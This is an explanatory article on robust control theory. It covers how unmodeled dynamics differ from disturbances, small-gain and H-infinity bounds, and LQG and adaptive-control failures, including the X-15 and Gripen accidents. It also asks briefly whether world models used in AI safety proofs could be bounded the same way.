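# Unmodeled dynamics and small-gain bounds in robust control, and their use as a boundary for AI safety proofs

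## What are unmodeled dynamics, and how do they differ from outside disturbances?

Robust control is the branch of control theory concerned with proving that a feedback system is stable even though the mathematical model used in the proof is incomplete. It developed from the late 1970s on, when control engineers began to include the size of their models' errors in the design calculation and work out how much error a given design could tolerate. Unmodeled dynamics are the parts of a physical system's behaviour that the model leaves out and that react to what the controller does. They need their own theory because they can destabilize a feedback loop that is stable in the model, and because a loop that handles outside disturbances such as wind, hills and noise well may still have no protection against them.

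### The parts of a loop

In a car's cruise control, the driver sets a speed, a sensor measures the actual speed, and a computer adjusts the throttle according to the difference. Engineers call the physical system under control (here the engine, transmission and body of the car) the plant, and they call the computer the controller. The plant and controller form a feedback loop because the throttle changes the speed and the speed changes the throttle. Åström and Murray (2008) point out in *Feedback Systems* that simple cause-and-effect reasoning about such a system is circular, so one has to analyse the loop as a whole. The loop is closed when the speed sensor is connected to the computer. If someone cuts the wire between them, the loop is open, and the throttle stays where it is whatever the car does.

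The engineer designs the controller from a nominal model, a simplified description of the plant. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, work one out for a car of 1600 kg travelling at 20 m/s in fourth gear. With a term added for the slope of the road, it comes to

dv/dt = −0.010 v + 1.32 u + d

where v is the deviation from the set speed in metres per second, u is the change in throttle from its flat-road position (on a scale where the fully open throttle is 1), and d is the acceleration due to the slope. A climb of 4 degrees makes d about −0.68 m/s². In open loop, with the throttle fixed, that climb would bring the car to a halt. Now close the loop with the simplest possible rule, u = −k v, which opens the throttle in proportion to the missing speed. The equation becomes dv/dt = −(0.010 + 1.32k) v + d, and for k = 0.5 the car settles about 1 m/s below the set speed. Practical cruise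 controllers add a term that goes on opening the throttle for as long as any error remains. In Murray and Åström's simulation of such a controller on the same climb, the throttle goes from 0.17 to almost fully open, the speed error stays below 1 m/s, and the car is back at its set speed after 20 seconds.

A loop is stable when bounded inputs give bounded outputs. Under the proportional rule, the equation shows that if the slope never contributes more than some acceleration D, the lasting speed error never exceeds D/(0.010 + 1.32k), however the slope varies. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, also require every signal inside the loop to stay bounded. For example, a controller can cancel an unstable tendency of the plant so that the output follows the driver's command, while a small outside push on the plant still makes the output grow without limit.

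### Size, frequency and gain

Statements about bounds need a measure of size. The usual choice in robust control is the energy norm, the square root of the integral of the squared signal over all time:

‖u‖ = (∫ u(t)² dt)^½

The integral is called energy because, for a current through a one-ohm resistor, it equals the energy the resistor gives off. Opening the throttle by 0.2 for 25 seconds gives a signal of norm (0.04 × 25)^½ = 1. A signal that never dies away, such as an endless climb, has infinite energy, so engineers use its average power or peak value instead.

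A system's frequency response describes how its output follows a sinusoidal input. If the throttle varies sinusoidally in a linear system, the speed settles into a sinusoid of the same frequency, with a different amplitude and a delay. The frequency response consists of the amplitude ratio and the delay at every frequency. For a linear time-invariant system, it fully describes how outputs depend on inputs.

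Gain is the largest factor by which a system can enlarge the norm of a signal that passes through it. For a stable linear system G it equals the peak of the frequency response, and control theorists call this number the H-infinity norm:

‖G‖∞ = the largest value of |G(iω)| over all frequencies ω

Doyle and colleagues prove the bound from the fact that the output's energy at each frequency is the input's energy there times |G(iω)|². The total energy therefore cannot grow by more than the square of the peak of |G(iω)|. An input can get arbitrarily close to that limit if its energy is concentrated near the peak frequency. The same limit applies to average power, so it remains useful for signals that never end.

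Take a simple lag, a device whose output y chases its input u with a time constant of τ seconds: τ dy/dt = u − y. Its frequency response has the magnitude

|G(iω)| = 1 / (1 + τ²ω²)^½

which is 1 at frequency zero, about 0.71 at ω = 1/τ, and falls towards zero from there. The gain is therefore exactly 1, whatever τ is. The lag delays signals and never enlarges them. The car itself is a lag with a multiplier in front. Its gain from throttle to speed is 1.32/0.010, or about 130 m/s per unit of throttle, and it reaches this only for extremely slow changes. For a rhythm of one radian per second, roughly one cycle every six seconds, the factor is down to 1.3.

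### Two ways for a model to be wrong

Doyle and colleagues write the imperfect model in one line:

y = (P + Δ) u + n

P is the nominal model, u is the command the controller sends to the plant, and y is the measured output. The external disturbance n is a signal that adds the same amount to the output whatever the controller does. The unmodeled dynamics, Δ, are a system that takes u as its input, so their contribution Δu vanishes when the controller is idle and grows when it sends larger commands. *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows the same thing in a diagram where a block takes in the controller's command and adds its output back to that command before it enters the nominal plant.

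For the cruise control, the hill is a disturbance because the road's slope doesn't depend on the throttle. Åström and Murray give the combustion processes in the engine and the small processing delay in its embedded computer as examples of unmodeled dynamics. The nominal model assumes that torque responds instantly to the throttle. In a real car it responds slightly later, and the size of the resulting torque error depends on how hard the controller has just been moving the throttle. For an aircraft, a gust of wind would be a disturbance, and the bending of the wing would be unmodeled dynamics. When the autopilot moves a control surface, the wing flexes, the motion sensors register the flexing along with the aircraft's flight motion, and the autopilot moves the surface again in response.

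A toy calculation brings out the difference. Let e be the speed error, and suppose the controller removes half of it each second. Compare a fixed push of 1 per second with an omitted effect equal to 0.6 times the error itself:

e(n+1) = 0.5 e(n) + 1

e(n+1) = 0.5 e(n) + 0.6 e(n)

Suppose the error starts at 0.01 in both cases. Under the fixed push, it climbs to 2 and stays there. A push of 10 would take it to 20, and no finite push would make it grow without limit. Under the proportional effect, the error grows by a tenth every second without limit, passing 1 after about 50 seconds and 100 after about 97. Yet the proportional effect starts out much smaller than the push, at 0.006 against 1, so an engineer who ranked the gaps in the model by measured size would have put it last. If the coefficient were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the error would shrink by a tenth each second toward zero. The ratio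 of the omitted effect to the signal that causes it, which is a gain, is therefore what has to be small.

In this example, the omitted effect stays below a fixed size only while the error stays small. Treating the effect as another hill, with a fixed maximum size, would therefore assume that the error stays small, which is what the proof was meant to establish.

Linearity matters for disturbances too. Murray and Åström also simulate a climb of 6 degrees, which is steep enough to hold the throttle fully open, so the controller cannot open it any further. The error is guaranteed to stay bounded in proportion to the disturbance only while the throttle is short of its limit.

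### The same trouble in the car

If torque in the cruise control with the proportional rule follows the throttle through two simple lags in a row, each with a time constant of T seconds, the loop can become unstable even though each lag has a gain of 1 and so amplifies nothing. At the frequency 1/T, each lag delays the signal by an eighth of a cycle and the car adds nearly a quarter, so the correction arrives about half a cycle late and pushes the speed in the direction it is already moving. Each trip around the loop at that frequency multiplies the signal's size by about 1.32kT/2. The oscillation grows if this factor is more than 1, so the limit is roughly T = 1.5/k. The table gives the exact limits for three controller settings, next to the lasting speed error on the 4-degree climb.

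| Throttle per m/s of error (k) | Speed error on the climb | Longest T for a stable loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 m/s | 3.2 s |
| 1 | 0.5 m/s | 1.6 s |
| 5 | 0.1 m/s | 0.3 s |

A more forceful controller reduces the hill's effect tenfold but also cuts the tolerable lag by about the same factor. An engineer who knew only about hills would keep raising k and would see no reason in the nominal model to stop, because without the lags the loop is stable for every positive k.

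Testing the plant by itself may not expose the problem either. Åström and Murray compare two plants, one a simple lag with a multiplier of 100 and the other the same plant followed by two further lags of 0.025 seconds each. In open loop, the two respond almost identically to a sudden change of input. When the output is fed straight back, the plain plant is stable and the one with the extra lags is unstable. (The multiplier would have to come down to about 84 for both to be stable.) They also give the opposite case, with the plants 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1). In open loop, the first settles and the second runs off without limit, but in closed loop they become 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99), which are nearly the same. A close match between model and plant in open-loop tests is therefore weak evidence that they will match in closed loop, and a poor match doesn't rule it out.

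### What engineers leave out, and why

The omissions are often deliberate. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, nominal models are commonly quite accurate for slow changes and less accurate for fast ones. Sometimes nobody measured the fast effects because the required performance did not justify the effort, or the designer understood them well but left them out because they were too unwieldy to include in the calculation. Doyle and colleagues hold that every model used for feedback design should include an allowance for unmodeled dynamics, particularly at high frequency.

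An incorrect number in an otherwise correct equation is easier to deal with than missing dynamics. For example, a car's mass changes with its passengers and luggage. Like missing dynamics, this error acts through the feedback loop, but the engineer can test the whole range of masses. Åström and Murray tested one fixed cruise controller with masses from 1600 to 2000 kg, three gears and speeds from 10 to 40 m/s. On a 3-degree climb, the largest speed error was between 0.2 and 0.6 m/s in all cases, and the car settled in about 15 seconds. With missing dynamics there is no number to vary, because the equation that would contain it is absent, so robust control puts an unknown block of limited gain in their place.

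Sorting real effects into disturbances and dynamics takes some care. Murray and Åström's notebook lists gravity, rolling friction and air drag together as a "disturbance force". But air drag depends on speed, which the controller regulates, so it belongs to the dynamics. In this case drag helps, because it rises when the car goes too fast and falls when it goes too slowly. If the designer had left it out of the model, the real loop would have been slightly more stable than the modeled one. An omitted effect that responds to the controller can be harmless or even useful, but a designer who knows only its size has to allow for the possibility that it is harmful.

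Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would base a safety proof on a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its environment. Any such model will leave out things that respond to those outputs. Can anyone bound these omissions the way an engineer bounds the lag between a throttle and a wheel?

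## What has happened when controllers trusted a wrong model?

Robust control grew out of disappointment with linear-quadratic-Gaussian control (LQG), the leading design method of the 1970s. LQG gives the best possible controller for a given model, but that controller can fail badly when the model is only slightly wrong. Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings during operation, have a similar weakness. The evidence for both weaknesses comes mainly from calculation and simulation. There were also real crashes of an X-15 rocket plane and two Gripen fighters, though several things went wrong at once in those.

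### Optimal control and Doyle's counterexample

An LQG designer models the plant as a linear system with Gaussian noise and chooses a quadratic cost, which penalizes the squares of the errors and of the control effort. The controller that minimizes the average cost has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the plant's internal state from noisy measurements, and a feedback rule multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to produce the command.

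Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, the introduction to a journal issue on stability margins, trace the move towards robustness to two LQG design studies of the mid-1970s. In one, a classified study for a Trident submarine, the controller unexpectedly brought the vessel to the surface in simulations with moderately rough seas. The other, for the F-8C Crusader aircraft, ended with advice that engineers modify the theoretical design with "common sense pragmatic techniques". Safonov and Fan blame both results on neglect of stability margins, but don't name a particular effect missing from the models. Engineers had used margins for single loops for decades, but by 1975 most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods.

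The first attempts to calculate margins for the newer designs were encouraging. At MIT in 1975, P. K. Wong proved that the feedback rule alone, with every state measured exactly, keeps the loop stable if the strength of the actuators drops by up to half or rises by any amount. A year later Safonov and Michael Athans added a tolerance of 60 degrees of phase, a sixth of a cycle of delay, in every input channel at once. Real controllers rarely measure every state, so it remained to be seen whether these guarantees would survive the addition of a Kalman filter. John Doyle showed in 1978 that they do not, with a plant that has only two states:

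dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the command, y the measurement, and w and v are independent white noises of intensity σ and 1. The number m is the actual strength of the actuator, which the designer takes to be exactly 1. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Working out the optimal controller gives a filter that corrects both state estimates by d times the gap between measured and predicted output, and a command equal to −f times the sum of the estimates, where

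d = 2 + (4 + σ)^½ and f = 2 + (4 + q)^½

The plant and filter together have four states, so stability depends on a polynomial of degree four, whose coefficients must all be positive. Two of them contain m:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

1 + (1 − m)df

At m = 1 both are positive. The second becomes negative once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df), and the first once m falls below 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df). As d and f grow, both limits approach 1. For d = f = 100, an actuator more than 0.01% stronger than the model assumes makes the loop unstable. A designer makes d and f large by penalizing errors heavily and assuming a lot of noise, which engineers at the time often did in the hope of a less sensitive design.

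Positive coefficients are necessary for stability but do not guarantee it. When q = σ = 1, the loop passes the full stability test only for m between about 0.92 and 1.056. Smaller values of q and σ hardly help, because d and f are always above 4, which keeps the upper limit below 1.0625. The same feedback rule is stable for every m above 0.47 when both states are measured and no filter is used.

The damage here comes from omitting a single number, the strength of the actuator. An LQG model represents everything the designer doesn't know as external noise, but an actuator that is too strong adds an error of (m − 1)u, which grows with the command u. The noise in this example makes matters worse because a steady w has no lasting effect on y. The filter therefore makes no allowance for a steady push at the input, which is what a too-strong actuator adds when the command is steady.

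A different noise assumption can restore the margins. The table gives the stable range of m for q = 1 when the designer changes only the noise used to calculate the filter.

| Noise assumed in designing the filter | Stable range of m |
|---|---|
| On both states, σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.056 |
| On the second state only, σ = 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 |
| On the second state only, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6 |
| On the second state only, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 |
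| No filter, both states measured | 0.47 upwards |

Moving the noise to the second state, where the command enters, does little by itself. The designer must also design the filter as if this noise were extremely strong, so the filter is no longer the best one for the real noise. Control theorists call this technique loop transfer recovery.

It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Process plants now widely use model predictive control, a close relative of LQG, and vanishing margins are rarely mentioned. Perhaps engineers who choose reasonable weights and noise models seldom run into the problem, and Doyle's noise, which hits both states equally, is an unusual choice. But Doyle held that similar examples are easy to construct for plants that are stable on their own. In *At least it's an ethos?*, lecture notes from a graduate seminar, Recht (2026) still calls the LQG policy "exceptionally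 fragile to model misspecification" and argues that real robustness comes from engineering expertise, including years of simulation and pilot programmes. The counterexample disproves the general guarantee however rare such cases are, so a designer has to check the margin of each LQG controller separately.

Theorists soon developed better ways of checking. According to Safonov and Fan's chronology, a Honeywell team that included Doyle, Safonov and Gunter Stein began in 1978 to measure the margins of several loops at once. The next year Doyle published an example of a system that looked safe when engineers tested each loop separately but was close to instability. The small-gain theorem, until then an "exotic plaything" of nonlinear theorists, became a central tool. In 1981 George Zames brought the H-infinity norm into control design, and in 1982 Doyle introduced the structured singular value.

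### Adaptive control and the Rohrs example

An adaptive controller learns the plant's behaviour as it runs, so it seemed to need less of a model at the start. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that such controllers were stable for any starting error in the plant's parameters. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) pointed out that these proofs assume the designer knows the form of the plant's equations. In particular, the designer must know how many more poles than zeros the plant has, which determines how fast its response falls off at high frequency. Every physical plant has extra fast dynamics that make the designer's number wrong.

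Their example has a first-order plant, which the designer knows about, followed by a fast second-order part, which the designer doesn't:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor is well damped, amplifies nothing, and settles in a fraction of a second. The controller's command is u = k_y y + k_r r, where r is the reference input (the value the output should follow), and the aim is to make the plant respond like the model 3/(s + 3). If e is the difference between the measured output and the model's output, the controller adjusts its two gains by

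dk_y/dt = −y e and dk_r/dt = −r e

For the first-order plant alone, every negative k_y gives a stable loop. With the fast part included, the loop is stable only down to k_y ≈ −17, where it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. The simulations started far from that limit, at k_y = −0.65.

Rohrs and colleagues first drove the system with a reference of 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, and it went unstable within 20 seconds. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output lags by half a cycle, so the corrections reinforce the error. The adaptation also amplifies signals at that frequency by a factor that grows steadily with time. A slightly larger sinusoid at 8 radians per second caused no instability. An engineer could avoid this failure by keeping fast signals out of the reference.

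Disturbances are harder to avoid. With a constant reference of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t on the output, the output seemed to settle while k_y drifted away, and within ten minutes the system was unstable. The mechanism is easiest to follow in another of their runs, with a reference of zero and a constant disturbance of 3. The model's output is then zero, so e equals y and the first adjustment rule becomes

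dk_y/dt = −y²

The gain k_y can therefore only fall. As it falls, the loop suppresses the disturbance better and y shrinks to about 3/(1 − 2k_y), but y never reaches zero, so the drift continues. If we treat the drift as slow and integrate, k_y passes −17 after about 800 seconds. With a disturbance one-tenth as large, k_y would still pass −17, but it would take a hundred times as long, or about 22 hours. Rohrs and colleagues also found that the time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains at the output. For much of the time before instability, someone watching only the output would see a nearly constant error and no sign of danger.

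The model omitted both the disturbance, which pushes the gain up, and the fast dynamics, which make a high gain unstable. A test with only one of these would have missed the failure, because the first-order plant stays stable however far the gain drifts, and the fast dynamics are harmless while the gain stays low.

In a commentary printed with the Rohrs paper, Karl Johan Åström thought infinite gain in the adaptation loop was an incomplete explanation and attributed the failure to uninformative data. Under a constant reference, any pair of gains with k_y + k_r = 0.5 gives the right steady output. The pairs (−0.65, 1.15) and (−20, 20.5) both satisfy this equation, but the second is unstable. The data can't distinguish between them, so a small disturbance can move the gains along the line of pairs that satisfy the equation. Adding a large enough slow sinusoid to the reference would determine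 both gains. Åström also suggested monitoring the reference and switching off adaptation whenever the reference carries too little information. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that such excitation helps but warned that it must be strong enough to outweigh the disturbances.

In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 paper softened this conclusion, accepting the algorithms where engineers could guarantee stable control by other means, such as switching to a known stable backup controller.

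Repairs took decades. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) places modifications to counter the instabilities in the 1980s, and guaranteed robustness margins only after 2000. Some of the early repairs stop the adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise, and others pull the gains back towards a preset value. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, proves robustness to unmodeled dynamics for linear plants whose states the controller can measure. The proof relies on a projection algorithm, which keeps the adjustable gains inside a chosen region. In the Rohrs example, keeping k_y above −10 would stop the drift before it reached the limit of −17. But that limit comes from the fast dynamics that the designer left out, so choosing a safe floor requires some bound on those dynamics.

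### The X-15 accident of 1967

An adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, had already flown on the X-15-3, one of three rocket planes that NASA and the US Air Force used for research at speeds up to Mach 6.7. The MH-96 worked on a simpler principle than the algorithms Rohrs studied. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it compared the aircraft's rate of pitch or roll with the rate the pilot had asked for, multiplied the difference by a variable gain, and moved the control surfaces accordingly. A second circuit raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then held the oscillation at a small preset size. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data, and the aircraft responded nearly the same way in thin air as in dense air. NASA judged the system highly reliable over 65 flights, but also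 reported that the gain had sometimes exceeded its critical value in flight, and that mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation then led to divergent motions of the aircraft.

On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported computer and instrument malfunction lights, and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, while the flight controller kept assuring him he was in good shape. The aircraft drifted sideways near the top of its climb and entered a spin. After three revolutions it came out of the spin in a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate,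 driving the control surfaces back and forth between their stops at 26 degrees per second, their maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the structural loads from this oscillation. At very high altitude the control surfaces have almost no air to work on, so the gain rises to its maximum, and it has to come down again as the aircraft descends. The scheme relied on small oscillations to show that the gain was too high, and it assumed that the surfaces could follow their commands. At full gain, the surfaces were moving as fast as they could and still could not follow them. On this account, the scheme left out the limits on the surfaces' speed and travel.

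In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky place the critical omission earlier in the flight. They built a nonlinear simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, while the adaptive gain oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings before the drift, or the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller handled the fault in the same simulation, and they conclude that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

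That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. The 80% figure is a modelling choice, and they had no recorded flight data, so they worked from the radio transcript. The modern controller's proof covers loss of effectiveness and limits on how far the surfaces can move, so they tested it on a fault it was designed to handle. The accident is also weaker evidence about models than the calculations of Doyle and Rohrs, because so much else went wrong. Barshi and colleagues fault managers for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment, and they also fault a cockpit instrument that had two modes. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also think the final oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96. NASA did not abandon adaptive control after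 the accident. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive system planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

### The Gripen accidents of 1989 and 1993

The limited speed of control surfaces played a clearer part in two crashes of the JAS 39 Gripen, Saab's Swedish fighter. The Gripen is deliberately unstable in pitch at low speed to make it more agile, so a computer has to correct it continuously. On 2 February 1989, the first prototype began to pitch up and down as it came in to land on its sixth flight. The swings grew, and the aircraft hit the runway and tumbled. On 8 August 1993, a production aircraft went out of control during a display over central Stockholm and crashed on an island there. Lars Rådeström was the pilot in both crashes and survived, ejecting from the second aircraft, and nobody on the ground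 died.

In 1993 the pilot's large, rapid stick movements, added to the computer's corrections, required the control surfaces to move faster than they could, a problem called rate limiting. A linear analysis leaves out this limit because in a linear model, doubling the command always doubles the speed of the movement. Saab's engineers knew that large, rapid stick movements could set off growing oscillations, but thought a pilot was very unlikely to make them in flight.

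If a sinusoidal command's peak speed is twice the actuator's rate limit, the control surface moves in a triangular wave that lags the command by 38 degrees and is about 64% as strong. At four times the limit, the lag is 67 degrees and the strength 32%. The ideal LQ controller with every state measured is guaranteed to tolerate a lag of 60 degrees or a drop in strength to one half, so the larger command exceeds both tolerances. A gentle test flight would show neither the lag nor the loss of strength, because the actuator follows commands accurately below its rate limit.

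The lag also makes the pilot's task harder. When an aircraft responds late, the pilot tends to make a bigger correction, which saturates the actuators further. Smith and Berry's *Analysis of Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Tendencies of YF-12 Aircraft* describes the same sequence in another fast jet. The pilot's abrupt corrections drove a servo in the stability system to its limits, and the added lag helped sustain the oscillation. Simulation does not reliably reveal the problem in advance. The Space Shuttle Orbiter, which probably went through more simulator testing than any earlier aircraft, had a serious oscillation of this kind in an early free-flight test.

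Gunter Stein, one of Rohrs's co-authors, discussed the 1989 crash in "Respect the Unstable", a lecture he gave that year and published in 2003. He argued that unstable plants are harder to control by an amount one can calculate, and he used a result from Hendrik Bode's work in the 1940s to do so. Let S(iω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω. If the plant has one unstable mode that grows like e^(pt), then under mild conditions every stabilizing linear controller satisfies

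∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = πp

with the integral taken over all positive frequencies. Where feedback suppresses disturbances, the logarithm is negative, so it must amplify them somewhere else by more than enough to compensate. Suppose the hardware lets the controller act only up to a frequency Ω. Then |S| must reach at least e^(πp/Ω) at some frequency. For p = 2 per second, a deviation that doubles about every third of a second, the minimum peak is 1.4 if Ω is 20 radians per second and 3.5 if Ω is 5. The higher the peak, the smaller the modelling error that can destabilize the loop.

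Stein's other warning was that a loop around an unstable plant is stable only locally. In the simplest case, dx/dt = px + u, the command u starts at zero and can change no faster than R per second. Even a controller that immediately changes u at the full rate in the right direction can recover only from a deviation smaller than R/p², so no control law can recover from a larger one. An aircraft twice as unstable, with the same actuators, can recover only from deviations a quarter as large. The linear model contains no such boundary, so a stability proof based on it would apply equally to small deviations and to those from which no controller could recover.

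After the second crash, Saab changed the control software so that the surfaces lagged less behind the commands when the actuators reached their rate limit. The limit did not change, but the designers now included it in their model.

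## How is the missing part of a model turned into a bounded block?

Saab's engineers could add the actuators' speed limit to their model because, after two crashes, they knew exactly which effect was missing. More often, engineers know only that something is missing and roughly how large its effect could be. In robust control, they keep the simple model and define a set of all plants whose response differs from the model's by no more than a stated amount at each frequency. They assume the true plant is somewhere in this set and look for a single controller that works for every plant in it.

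### The nominal model, the weight and Δ

Engineers write a linear plant as a transfer function, an expression in a variable s that gives the frequency response when s = iω. The car under cruise control, for instance, is P = 1.32/(s + 0.010). There are two common ways to build a set around a nominal model P:

P_true = P + WΔ (additive)

P_true = P(1 + WΔ) (multiplicative)

Here Δ can be any stable linear system with a gain of at most 1. The engineer chooses the weight W, which is a function of frequency. In the additive form, |W(iω)| is the largest error in the response at frequency ω. In the multiplicative form, it is the largest error as a fraction of the model's response. In both forms, W contains everything the engineer knows about the error's size.

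Without the weight, a constant bound on the whole error would allow a very large relative error wherever the plant's response is small, as Lall (2001) points out in *LFTs and robustness*. The car's response to the throttle is about 130 m/s per unit for very slow changes and 0.13 m/s per unit at 10 radians per second. An error of 1 m/s per unit is therefore less than 1% of the slow response and more than 700% of the fast one.

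Multiplicative weights usually rise with frequency because the effects that engineers leave out are mostly fast, but additive weights need not rise. For example, if the car's torque lags the throttle by 0.2 seconds, the additive error stays close to 0.26 m/s per unit of throttle from 0.05 to 1 radian per second. It falls at higher frequencies because the car responds less to faster changes in throttle.

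### A weight for a neglected lag

Suppose the true plant is the model followed by a simple lag, P/(τs + 1). The relative error is

1/(τs + 1) − 1 = −τs/(τs + 1)

and its magnitude is ωτ/(1 + ω²τ²)^½. This comes to 10% at ωτ = 0.1 and 71% at ωτ = 1, and it tends to 100% at high frequencies. At ωτ = 1 the lag weakens the signal by only 29%, and the rest of the error comes from the delay of an eighth of a cycle.

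The smallest weight that covers this error is W = τs/(τs + 1), and the true plant then corresponds to Δ = −1. The same weight covers every shorter lag, so the engineer needs only an upper limit on τ. It does not cover two lags in a row, whose relative error can exceed 100%. Doubling the weight is enough for those:

| ωτ | Error from one lag | Error from two lags | Weight 2τs/(τs + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
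| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 82% | 89% |
| 1 | 71% | 112% | 141% |
| 2 | 89% | 113% | 179% |
| 10 | 100% | 101% | 199% |

A pure delay of up to θ seconds can cause an even larger relative error, reaching 200% at the frequency π/θ, where it can shift the signal by half a cycle and so reverse it. MIT OpenCourseWare suggests a weight for this case that approaches 200% but never reaches it, so it doesn't quite cover the longest delays. Even a small shortfall matters because the proof applies only to plants inside the set. The weight 2.2θs/(θs + 1) does cover the longest delays.

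An uncertain number fits the same form. If the car's mass lies between 1600 and 2000 kg, the factor 1.32 in the model can be anywhere from 1.06 to 1.32. Ignoring the small term 0.010, the engineer sets the nominal value to the midpoint, 1.19, and uses a constant weight of 11%. MIT OpenCourseWare's recipe for a more general collection of candidate plants is to calculate each plant's relative error at every frequency and choose a W that lies above the largest error. The recipe assumes that the list of candidates is complete, which has to be justified separately.

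### Which plants are in the set

At any frequency, the ratio of the true response to the modeled one is a complex number within a distance |W| of 1. With |W| = 0.5, the true response can be half to one and a half times as strong as the model predicts, and its phase can be off by up to 30 degrees. Once |W| exceeds 1, the ratio can be zero or negative, so the engineer no longer assumes even that the plant responds in the expected direction. In the table, |W| exceeds 1 from about ωτ = 0.58 upwards.

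The set also contains plants of any order. A plant with fifty extra lags belongs to it as long as their combined error stays under the weight, and nobody has to write down the fifty equations. But the set is larger than necessary when the only unknown is a number such as the car's mass. The constant weight of 11% allows phase shifts of up to 6 degrees, which a change of mass alone would not produce at high frequencies. The method is therefore conservative, because a controller that works for the whole set must also work for some cars that cannot exist.

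MIT OpenCourseWare's example of a flexible beam shows what it means to leave the phase unknown. A motor turns one end of the beam and a sensor measures the position of the tip. The nominal model, 6.28/s², treats the beam as rigid, and a controller designed for it settles in a fraction of a second. Bending adds the term 12.56/(s² + 0.707s + 28), which resonates near 5.3 radians per second, where the relative error reaches about 1500%. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the controller is unstable on the bending beam, but the equations in the example give a stable loop that rings for many seconds. With the sensor at the far end from the motor, one would expect the bending term to be subtracted from the rigid motion instead of added, and subtracting it makes the loop unstable.

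Both versions of the beam are in the multiplicative set, because they differ only in the sign of Δ. A controller for the whole set must work for both. The one MIT OpenCourseWare proposes does, but it responds exactly a thousand times more slowly than the original. Slowing the original by a factor of about 45 would have been enough, so most of the lost speed comes from the choice of controller, not from the unknown sign.

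Plants whose error exceeds the weight at even one frequency are outside the set. For the beam, the relative error is below 10% at all frequencies up to 1.1 radians per second, so an engineer who tested only slow movements and extrapolated would set the weight far too low at the resonance. Because Δ and W are stable, the set also excludes plants with unstable modes that the nominal model lacks. Every plant in the additive set has exactly the same unstable modes as the nominal model, while a plant in the multiplicative set can have fewer. The engineer has to find the unstable modes by careful modelling beforehand, because the weight cannot cover any that the model misses.

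### Pulling the unknowns out of the diagram

The next step is to redraw the feedback loop so that everything unknown sits in one block and everything known in another. Take the cruise control with the proportional rule u = −kv and a multiplicative error. Let p be the signal that enters Δ and q the signal that leaves it. Then

p = W u, q = Δp, v = P(u + q), u = −k v

Now remove Δ and work out how p depends on q. Substituting for v gives u = −kP(u + q), so u = −kP/(1 + kP) × q, and therefore

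p = M q, where M = −W kP/(1 + kP)

For k = 0.5, M is −W × 0.66/(s + 0.67). The original loop is now a loop of two blocks, in which M turns q into p and Δ turns p back into q. M contains the car model, the controller and the weight, all of which the engineer knows. The hill and the driver's set speed are left out because outside signals do not affect the stability of a linear loop. With an additive error, the same steps give M = −Wk/(1 + kP).

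Lall applies the procedure to a mass on a spring with a damper, which obeys mẍ + cẋ + kx = u. The mass m is known to within 10%, the damping c to within 20% and the stiffness k to within 30%. Each unknown is its nominal value plus a deviation, such as k = k₀(1 + 0.3δ_k) with δ_k between −1 and 1. Moving the deviations to one side gives

m₀ẍ + c₀ẋ + k₀x = u − q_m − q_c − q_k

where q_m = δ_m(0.1m₀ẍ), q_c = δ_c(0.2c₀ẋ) and q_k = δ_k(0.3k₀x). Each deviation now has one input and one output of its own. Stacking the three inputs into a list p and the three outputs into a list q gives q = Δp again, with Δ a matrix that has δ_m, δ_c and δ_k on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

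Δ is block-diagonal like this whenever the errors have several sources. The sources can be uncertain numbers, as here, or unmodeled dynamics in different parts of a system, such as a throttle and a speed sensor, each with an unknown lag. The off-diagonal zeros mean that the sensor's error does not depend directly on the throttle command, and the throttle's error does not depend directly on the sensor's input. A stability test that ignores these zeros is still valid but more conservative, whereas the structured singular value takes them into account.

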